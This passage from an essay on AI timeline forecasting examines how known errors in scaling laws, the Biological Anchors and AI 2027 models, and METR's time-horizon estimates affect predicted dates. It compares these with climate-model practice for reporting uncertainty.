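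If savings depend on scale, growth in compute and progress in algorithms are no longer separate inputs. In the example above, when compute grows fivefold a year, the new method's advantage over the old one grows by about 50 percent a year even if nobody invents anything. A forecaster who treats that rate as constant will overestimate progress when growth in compute slows. If compute only doubles each year, the advantage grows by 19 percent a year. A millionfold increase in effective compute then takes about 16 years, but the forecaster predicts fewer than 13.

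This error makes the predicted date too early, so unlike Cotra's low estimate, it could invalidate a bound. Crox partly allowed for this by slowing algorithmic progress in his scenarios at half the rate at which he slowed compute, but he chose that proportion by judgement.

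## Other reasons forecasters give for relying on flawed models

A model can serve as a bound only if the forecaster knows whether it predicts too high or too low. When nobody knows, forecasters give other reasons for using flawed models. They argue that a false model can be good enough for a particular question, that several flawed models agree, that most errors are tiny compared with the growth of compute, or that the only alternative is guessing.

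### Adequacy for purpose

In the 1970s the statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. One of his examples was the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys exactly but which is close enough for many calculations. People often quote Box as if he had shown that their own model is useful. He also told scientists to look for the errors that matter.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that climate scientists can use evidence to test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as projecting the change in global average temperature over a century to within a certain margin. She thought it made no sense to ask whether evidence confirms a model as true, because scientists already know that their models misrepresent clouds and much else. A model could be adequate for projecting global temperature and still be useless for predicting rainfall in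 one valley.

This defence works only if the question depends on just part of what the model describes and the model's known errors barely affect that part. Kaplan's law met both conditions for predicting that larger models would keep improving, but not for deciding how to allocate a compute budget.

A flawed scaling-law model can still be good enough to forecast that AI will be more capable in two years, because that depends mostly on whether the slope of the curve stays positive. Forecasting the year in which AI systems can take over research also requires knowing the shape of the curve up to that point and how capable the systems must be to do it. An error in either changes the date, so the same model can be too inaccurate for that forecast.

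Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, similarly thinks extrapolation often predicts the rate of progress well on tasks that AI systems can already do to some minimal standard, but badly on tasks they can't do yet. He reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time, which doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

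Erdil also discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20 percent) by the share of that work worth automating (23 percent) and the average cost saving (about 15 percent). Erdil calls this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but not for whatever AI becomes in a decade.

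Judging models by their purpose can excuse any failed forecast, because its author can say that the model was never meant for that question. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2035 against what happens that year.

Parker's approach gives a partial answer, which is to look for results that an adequate model would probably produce and an inadequate one probably wouldn't. If modellers tuned a climate model to match past temperatures, the match is weak evidence that the model is adequate, because an inadequate model would have matched them too. For the same reason, the close fit of the four growth curves in the METR reanalysis can't show that any of them is adequate for forecasting when AI will be able to complete month-long projects.

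Better evidence comes from testing the method on a period that has already ended. For a five-year forecast, a forecaster can use only the data available in 2021 and compare the forecast with what had happened by 2026. METR's record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so it is long enough for only one such test. The forecaster can also change the parts of the model that are probably wrong and see whether the forecast changes. If the forecast date moves by a decade, the model isn't suitable for forecasting the date, even if it predicts next year's scores well.

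It also helps to say in advance what results would count against the model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the power law for loss can be falsified, since loss could stop falling. The claim that new abilities will emerge unpredictably as AI models grow can't be, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. A forecaster who uses a scaling law to predict new abilities has to name an ability and a date before any result can show that the law is adequate.

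Climate modellers can rely on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that hold outside the range of their data. AI forecasters have no comparable guarantee that a scaling trend will hold. Whether a scaling model is adequate for forecasting ten years ahead therefore depends mostly on an argument that the process behind the trend will continue, and a good fit to past data isn't enough to show that.

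### Agreement between differently wrong models

Forecasters with several flawed models are sometimes reassured when the models agree. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of this in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that models in population biology have to simplify, so biologists should build several that simplify in different ways. If all of them lead to the same result, it probably comes from what they have in common and not from any one simplification.

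The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves a result only if one of the models is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a false assumption. Levins replied that biologists choose the part the models share based on observation, and that comparing models shows which results follow from that part. This is a good reply where such observations exist, but it means agreement can't replace evidence for the shared part.

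The value of agreement between models also depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose three models each predict that AI will reach some goal by 2035. Each had an 80 percent chance of making that prediction if AI will reach the goal by then, and a 40 percent chance if it won't. A forecaster who starts at even odds and consults one model should move to 67 percent. If the three models err independently, their agreement justifies 89 percent. If all three answers come from the same input, the forecaster should stay at 67 percent. If these two cases are equally likely, the forecaster should move to 74 percent.

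The best-known AI timeline models have a lot in common. The table includes two that came with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025.

| Model | What sets the target | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | Trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms |
| Direct Approach | The Chinchilla formula and guesses about human judges | Trends in spending, hardware and algorithms |
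| Davidson's model | 10^36 FLOP, in line with Biological Anchors | Similar trends, plus AI speeding up research |
| Crox's update of Davidson | A lower requirement, based on the tasks AI could do in 2024 | Epoch's measurements of those trends, plus the same feedback |
| AI 2027, time horizons | Forecasters' judgement of the horizon needed | METR's trend, plus AI speeding up research |
| AI 2027, benchmarks and gaps | Forecasters' estimates of what remains after a benchmark | METR's trend for part of the way, plus the same feedback |

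Four of the models depend on growth in effective compute, and the other two on METR's time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Davidson's work inspired many of the group's modelling choices. If growth in compute stalled, all six dates would probably be too early, so even if the models agreed, they would count as far fewer than six independent forecasts.

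The two AI 2027 models overlap most. With one forecaster's inputs, their median dates were August 2027 and December 2028. Both use the same method to calculate how much AI speeds up research, so a mistake in that method would push both dates in the same direction.

Comparing models can still expose results that come from a simplification, as Levins intended. In Davidson's model, for example, a forecaster might raise the compute needed for full automation to a thousand times what Davidson assumed, but leave the requirement for automating 20 percent of tasks unchanged. The model then predicts that AI will automate 6 percent of tasks about two and a half years earlier.

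The code spaces out the compute requirements for every level of automation according to the ratio between the compute needed for 100 percent automation and for 20 percent. Raising that ratio from 10^4 to 10^7 therefore cuts the compute needed for 5 percent automation about twelvefold, even though making the hardest tasks harder shouldn't make the easy ones easier. The effect disappears if the code sets the lower levels separately.

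### Errors on a logarithmic scale

Fast growth in compute gives forecasters another defence. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is close to Alexander's estimate for the period since 2020, and AI turns out to need twice as much of it as a model assumed. Developers make up the difference in

log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30 years

or less than four months. Even a tenfold error costs only a year. On this view, it's hardly worth arguing about whether the brain performs 10^15 operations a second or 2×10^15.

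The defence is sound for errors in the compute required (R) or the compute developers have now (C₀), but not for errors in rates. In the formula for the Biological Anchors dates, log(R/C₀)/log g, doubling R adds log 2/log g years however distant the target is. An error in the growth rate g changes the amount of progress every year, so the resulting error in the date is larger for more distant targets.

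A scaling law's exponent behaves like the growth rate. If the exponent is 0.135 instead of 0.15, the distance to a given loss is 11 percent longer on a logarithmic scale of compute. The table shows how many years three errors add.

| Increase needed in effective compute | Expected wait at tenfold growth | Requirement is twice as high | Growth is fivefold, not tenfold | Exponent is 0.135, not 0.15 |
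|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 3 years | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Millionfold | 6 years | +0.3 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Trillionfold | 12 years | +0.3 | +5.2 | +1.3 |

Forecasters can tolerate rough guesses about levels if they measure rates carefully. Cotra did the opposite, putting far more work into her model's anchors than into the rate of algorithmic progress, and the model failed.

The defence also requires effective compute to be growing fast when developers approach the target. If it only doubles in the final year, a twofold error takes that whole year to make up. Such slow growth probably also explains why the Direct Approach's median shifted by ten years after the Chinchilla refit.

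An error that hardly affects a forecast date may matter for other purposes. For example, a company that needs twice as much compute as it planned for a training run has to pay for the extra compute now.

### The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model

The claim that a flawed model is better than none was central to a long argument about AI 2027. In that scenario, a leading company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, and AI systems far more capable than people follow within a year. The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

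The simpler of the two AI 2027 models extends METR's trend. It starts in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon first doubles in about 4.5 months. In some simulations every later doubling takes as long, while in others each takes 10 percent less time than the one before. A separate calculation speeds up progress as AI systems help with research. The superhuman coder arrives soon after the horizon passes a threshold, which one forecaster put at six weeks of work and another at ten years.

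Without the help from AI systems, the accelerating curve completes n doublings in

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the curve fits an infinite number of doublings into 45 months. This makes the choice of threshold much less important. Six weeks of work is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and ten years is about 16. Choosing the higher threshold adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but fewer than 8 on the accelerating curve.

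In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a detailed critique, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. The time this curve takes to reach an infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so it would be 45 months whether a forecaster began with 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The model gave the curve 45 percent of its weight with little argument for it, and treated the 10 percent reduction as exact. titotal also found a different curve that fitted METR's data about equally well with the same number of constants. It gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the accelerating curve's horizon was already infinite.

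The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran the accelerating version backwards from 2025, the results didn't match the horizons METR had measured. That version also implied that AI tools slowed AI research by about 40 percent in 2022, which few people believe.

titotal's other complaint was about presentation. A graph that the AI Futures Project's members shared as evidence for their prediction didn't come from the model. The write-up also fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead. In titotal's view, the code and graphs made guesswork look like rigorous research.

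The AI Futures Project replied in full in December 2025 and traced most of the mismatch with the past to a bug. The group assumed that AI tools made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two speeds, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had meant to average only the gains above normal speed this way, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, though the group admitted that this was partly luck.

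Further corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The group called changes of this size normal in a young field. But the corrections added 27 months to a median that was originally 28 months after publication. A model with errors that large could support the claim that 2027 was possible, but not a claim about which year was most likely.

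The group also accepted that its graph showed a separate, simplified curve, which turned out to have its own bug. It added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

It kept the accelerating curve and now thinks the curve deserved more than 45 percent of the weight. Time horizons compare AI systems with people, so a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

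*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also answers the point about nanoseconds. The ease of the next doubling should depend on what AI systems can already do, not on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If the true horizon in 2025 was 7.5 minutes, the forecaster should add one slower doubling of 4.5/0.9 = 5 months at the beginning.

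That answer is right, but the argument from infinite horizons doesn't show when growth starts to accelerate or by how much. Lifland tested the formula by estimating how hard doublings would be at various horizons, without first working out what his estimates implied. Those estimates suggested that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. This matters for a forecast about the next few years because the short horizons come first.

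The AI Futures Project released a new model on 31 December 2025. It kept the formula but reduced the typical change per doubling from 10 percent to 8 percent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that difference alone delays the point at which the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

### Explicit models against judgement

The group's broader defence was that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It argued that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is in effect betting that it won't soon reduce the degree's value. *The practical value of flawed models*, a forum post that accepts many of titotal's technical criticisms, similarly argues that people who reject a model still act on some view of the future, often an unexamined assumption that things will stay as they are.

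But a bad model can be worse than none if people trust it more than they would trust a guess. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank slightly, on average, when public debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP. Politicians cited their work in support of spending cuts, and it probably had more influence than an economist's hunch would have had. Three years later, other economists found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five of the 20 countries. After this and other corrections, average growth above the 90 percent threshold was 2.2 percent.

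However, other people can find errors in an explicit model, which they can't do with a hunch. The economists found the mistake because they had a spreadsheet to check, and titotal found the AI 2027 bug because the group had published its code. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi remarks that people get criticism as thorough as titotal's by posting a wrong answer at length.

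Lifland had also used his judgement to adjust the AI 2027 model's forecast before anyone found the bug. At publication, his median was 2030, later than either model's, because he expected the factors the models left out to cause delays. The repaired time-horizon model gives late 2029. The scenario's date also came from judgement. The team first took it from the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, who had based it partly on a crude early version of the modelling. The published model therefore served more to expose the forecast to criticism than to produce it.

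Psychologists have compared simple models with expert judgement for decades, and the models usually do at least as well. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that this can hold even if the weights in the model are wrong. In one study he described, judges predicted graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Weighting all ten pieces equally gave a correlation of 0.60. But such studies involve many similar cases with known outcomes, and transformative AI has no such cases. Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead are more like the predictions in these studies.

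Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI research. The table compares their median predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened, and adds two predictions from AI 2027. Revenues are annualised.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Survey: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
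| Survey: OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey: Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey: revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027: OpenAI's revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |

These results don't show whether AI 2027 or the survey was more accurate. Both overestimated SWE-bench scores. AI 2027 did better on revenue, but it covered only one company and had more recent figures. Epoch AI suggests that the survey underestimated Cybench scores partly because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, which counts in favour of simple models. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so one-year accuracy is little help in judging who will be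 right over ten years.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The group was grading its own predictions. Averaging the 15 predictions individually instead of by category gives 75 percent, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. At 65 percent of the pace, the scenario's 2027 events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

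The forecast for time horizons looks like a success or a clear miss depending on which curve counts as the prediction. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from the original model, chosen from simulations that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had shared. The group had said that titotal exaggerated the graph's importance, but the gap between these results shows that titotal's complaint was serious.

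Experts' unaided forecasts have also erred in the other direction. The 2022 tournament that later supplied alternative inputs for the Direct Approach brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* finds that both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

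The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the institute's regular panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact compared with nine months earlier.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, while the tournament's forecasters predicted slower progress. These errors concern different questions and periods, so they don't imply that the truth lies halfway between the two. But they suggest that a forecaster who rejects an explicit model and relies on expert opinion instead may be exchanging one bias for another.

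### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people respond to a discredited model by assuming that nothing will happen. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027, named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which people conclude that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Doubt about a model is a reason to give its date less weight, but it isn't evidence for a distant date.

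Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by a certain year, and a forecaster thinks the model has a 20 percent chance of being any good. If the model is no good, the forecaster would put the chance at 5 percent on other grounds. The combined probability is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14 percent. To get close to zero, the forecaster would have to be almost certain that the model is worthless and have separate reasons to think transformative AI won't arrive by then.

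Erdil makes a similar adjustment to a rough estimate of his own. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take between 10^30 and 10^45 FLOP in total, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The lower figure is a high guess at what people have used so far, and the upper one is his limit for evolution. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI. He then halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong. This is a severe discount, equivalent to assuming a 50 percent chance that the model is wrong and no chance of human-level AI if it is.

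titotal didn't commit the fallacy, but recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that could backfire badly. The AI Futures Project agrees with the advice but finds it hard to apply without probabilities. An equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next thousand years would call for different plans from a forecast that gave some weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies.

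In AI policy, there may be no plan that works well whether advanced AI arrives soon or decades from now. *The practical value of flawed models* points out that someone who expects it within a few years might work with the current government right away, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between the two could do badly in both cases.

A small probability that AI will arrive early does not justify acting as though the model were right. A precaution is worth taking if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × K, where p is the probability that AI arrives early, B is the benefit of the precaution if it does, and K is the loss from taking the precaution if it doesn't. At the AI 2027 model's original probability of 55 percent, the benefit must be more than about 0.8 times the loss. At the corrected 30 percent, it must be more than about 2.3 times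 the loss, and at 14 percent, about 6 times. Precautions that require little sacrifice and protect against very large harms are worth taking at all three probabilities. A closer decision, such as leaving university early to work on AI safety, might be worth it at 55 percent but not at 30.

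## How to report a model's known errors

Anyone making such a decision needs the forecaster to disclose enough to judge how far to trust the probability. Papers on scaling laws often leave out details that another researcher would need to repeat the fit, let alone judge how wrong it might be. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 51 papers in their survey provided each of the following.

| What the paper provides | Papers, out of 51 |
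|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| A description of how the researchers evaluated the models | 29 |
| A description of how they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| The models' scores, or the trained models themselves | 17 |

Fifteen papers don't explain how they counted parameters or compute, and much of Kaplan's error came from this kind of detail. The survey marks only 25 papers as having validated their scaling law, mostly by checking it against larger models.

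Li's group showed why these details matter by refitting scaling laws and changing one choice at a time. When they used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP. When they used only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Readers need to know which runs went into a fit to tell whether its optimum is a discovery or a consequence of that choice.

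The fitted constants also depended on where the search for them started. Li's group fitted the Chinchilla formula to the reconstructed Hoffmann data, starting from Hoffmann's published constants, and got almost the same constants back. When they searched from 4,500 starting points, they found constants that fitted better. The group also tried Kaplan's formula, but their fits kept implying that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They attributed this partly to the lack of detail about the procedure in Kaplan's paper.

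One proposed checklist has four parts, which cover the formula and its assumptions, the training set-up, how the researchers collected their measurements, and the fitting method. Typical questions are whether the parameter counts leave out embeddings, whether the researchers dropped any outliers, and how they checked that the law was correct. The answers would let other people find a law's errors. But the checklist has no questions about how large the known errors are or how they affect a forecast.

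### Three ways to widen an interval

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the formula has the right form, that the inputs are correct, and that future systems will resemble the sample. If any of these assumptions is false, the interval can be too narrow, as the straight line's was in the five-run example. A forecaster who knows about such a fault can allow for it in at least three ways.

The simplest way to report a model's known errors is to repeat the forecast with rival formulas and publish all the results. This works well when the answer depends on a choice between a few known curves. In the reanalysis of METR's data, for example, a reader learns more from seeing that one curve levels off before reaching a one-month horizon than from any interval around the other three.

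However, the spread between rival formulas covers only the formulas that someone tried. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has the same problem with a much larger collection of 25 to 42 climate models for each emissions scenario. In an explainer available from MetLink (2020), the IPCC warns that the spread between models understates the uncertainty because there are few models, nobody chose them systematically, and they all share some faults.

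Another way is to add a discrepancy term, as O'Hagan recommends. In the invented figures used earlier, the loss at 10^26 FLOP is 1.80 nats and the floor is 1.7. Suppose the fit gives a standard error of 0.01 nats, and the forecaster thinks the formula itself could easily be off by another 0.02. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is

√(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.022 nats

Adding an allowance of 0.02 nats for the model's known error widens the 95 percent interval from about 0.02 nats on either side to about 0.044. An error at the upper end of the interval is then equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of 11 instead of 3. The allowance isn't excessive, since the Chinchilla form missed the held-out Farseer runs by 2.34 percent on average, or about 0.04 nats at this loss.

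The IPCC keeps the interval from its climate models but lowers the probability attached to it. Its *Summary for Policymakers* (2013), part of the Fifth Assessment Report, projects that under the highest emissions scenario the world will be 2.6 to 4.8°C warmer at the end of this century than in 1986–2005. This range contains the middle 90 percent of the models' results, but the IPCC calls it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of 66 to 100 percent. In a note under the table, the IPCC explains that it made this assessment "after accounting for additional uncertainties or different levels of confidence in models".

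The word "likely" makes a large difference. If the models' 90 percent range has only a 66 percent chance of containing the truth, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a range with a 90 percent chance would be about 1.7 times as wide, from roughly 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC didn't publish this wider range, and 66 percent is the lowest probability that "likely" allows. But readers who take the published range for a 90 percent interval are more confident than the panel was.

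Lowering the probability suits errors of unknown direction. When the IPCC had evidence about an error's direction, it moved the range instead. It judged a rise of 0.3 to 0.7°C likely for 2016–2035, lower than the models' raw range. Climate Lab Book's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows the panel's figure with both ranges, so readers can see how much of the forecast is judgement.

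The panel also said that its sea-level range left out a possible collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea bed. It said that only this could raise sea level substantially above the likely range this century, and it had medium confidence that the extra rise would be no more than several tenths of a metre. Readers therefore know what the range omits and roughly how much higher sea level could rise because of it.

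AI forecasters can borrow the format, but the 66 percent figure is harder for them to justify because they have no physical laws to check their models against. Someone who relabels a 90 percent range of dates for transformative AI as 66 percent has little basis for choosing 66 over 50, and should say that the figure is a judgement.

### METR's account of its own errors

METR provides the most detailed recent example in AI. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its time horizon estimates and published a note on what else might be wrong with them.

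METR estimates the chance that an AI model completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI model's 50 percent time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the standard S-curve. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50 percent horizon when METR wrote the note, at about 12 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6.

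The mistake was a penalty in the fitting code on large values of the slope β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so most of the data for the strongest models come from tasks they usually complete. A shallower curve through those high success rates falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, which means the mistake had inflated them by up to 25 percent. The penalty had also tended to lower weak models' horizons, so growth looked slightly faster than it was.

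METR then listed the other sources of error it considered most important.

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the test includes | Often a factor of two either way | No separate figure |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Mostly small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
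| Errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | About 20% higher, but anything from 0 to 50% is possible |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear | Unclear |

The shape of the curve matters because AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's method favors curves that give high probabilities to the observed results. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9 percent counts about ten times as heavily as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 50 percent, so a few such failures flatten the curve. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled.

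METR tried about a dozen alternatives. Some used S-curves with thicker tails, some capped the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, and some assumed no formula at all. METR compared them by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The version that gave every AI model the same slope predicted best. The slopes are unlikely to be exactly equal, but estimating each one separately added more error from noise than it removed from bias. From METR's figures, this version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, about 30 percent below the headline figure.

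Leaving out the public tasks cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, because Opus 4.6 did far better on those than its predecessor did. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

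METR was least sure about the error in its task lengths. It estimates that 80 percent of single attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because some are at the top of the list only through error. This inflates the horizons of models whose estimates depend on those tasks.

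To estimate how much the noise in its task lengths affected the time horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extended that trend back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR pointed out that this method extrapolates beyond the data. Adding as much noise as the lengths already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

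Corrections for separate errors can overlap, so readers who combine them from a table may get the wrong result. For Opus 4.6, applying both the 35 percent reduction for the curve and the 30 percent reduction for task lengths would give a horizon of about five and a half hours. These two corrections overlap, and after METR adjusted for errors in task lengths, four different curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR deserves credit for publishing these combined figures, which most lists of limitations omit.

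### Errors that stay inside the interval

METR concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis, and that reasonable alternative analyses generally give results within its published confidence intervals. It calculates those intervals by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore account for chance in which tasks the test includes, but not for uncertainty about the curve's shape or errors in task lengths.

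The conclusion about tasks is probably right, but a corrected estimate that stays inside the interval is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the known errors push recent 50 percent horizons in the same direction. Suppose an analysis estimates a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 24, and an error inflates the estimate by half. Without the error, the estimate would be 8 hours, which is inside the published interval, but the interval would run from 4 to 16 hours. Intervals built the published way would contain the true value about 79 percent of the time instead of 95. When a forecaster knows the direction of an error, correcting the estimate is better than pointing out that the interval is wide.

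In January 2026, METR published a piece in which a main author of the original time-horizon paper listed conclusions that its results don't support. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

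He also ruled out several common interpretations. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI system works alone for four hours, or that people can hand over any shorter task, since some tasks need a success rate above 98 percent. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but METR has about 230 in total. The 80 percent horizon isn't an independent check on the 50 percent one, because both are calculated from the same two constants.

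He still defended the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. Many of the errors affect all AI models alike, so they shift the whole line without changing its slope. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one of the faster growth in recent years, because METR has no human completion times for most of the longest tasks. He acknowledged that if METR has misjudged the lengths of those tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

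### What the headline chart leaves out

METR prints confidence intervals on its chart of time horizons. But the chart does not show that the best-predicting curve gives Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon, that most known errors have the same sign, or how few tasks separate one model from the next.

During 2025 the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late that year, reports that only 14 of METR's tasks were of that length. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's horizon considerably. The post gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50 percent horizon of only 59 minutes, because failing all six tasks lasting two to four hours pulled its curve down.

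The post also suggested that METR's S-curve more or less guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR employee replied with a chart that used straight lines instead of S-curves, and the trend was still exponential. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length. The intervals were wider but the trend was much the same, and the post's author came to think the choice of curve didn't matter. The exchange supports METR's January position that the trend is more robust than any point on it. It doesn't resolve the author's other worry, that AI companies concentrate on the same kinds of task as METR's test.

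METR doesn't say in either note how much the errors would change a forecast, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose the best horizon rose from 1.5 to 12 hours in a year, doubling every four months. It would then reach 167 hours, or one month of work, in a little over 15 months. If every horizon were 50% too high, the forecast date would be about two months later. If only the newest horizon were 50% too high, and should be 8 hours, the doubling time would be five months and reaching 167 hours would take almost 22 months, about half a year longer than first forecast.

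Some forecasts are far more sensitive to their assumptions. According to METR's January statement, changing the rate at which doublings get shorter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little evidence about that rate. Readers can see the weakness from that range without knowing how the model works.

### Whether caveats do any good

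One objection to disclosing a model's known errors is that readers remember the number and forget the warnings. Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* includes an imagined conversation with Open Philanthropy, part of which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. In the quoted part, Yudkowsky asks whether the organisation's forecast puts human-level AI about 30 years away, "with however many caveats and however elaborate the probabilistic methods". In his view, the caveats don't change the forecast's main claim.

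The reception of Biological Anchors partly supports his view. Cotra wrote that her model was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI", only the probability that developers could afford the compute for it. Alexander left out that distinction when he summarised the result in *Biological Anchors*, though Cotra had partly invited this by recommending the output as a rough central estimate. The median date of 2052 also circulated despite her warning about algorithmic progress.

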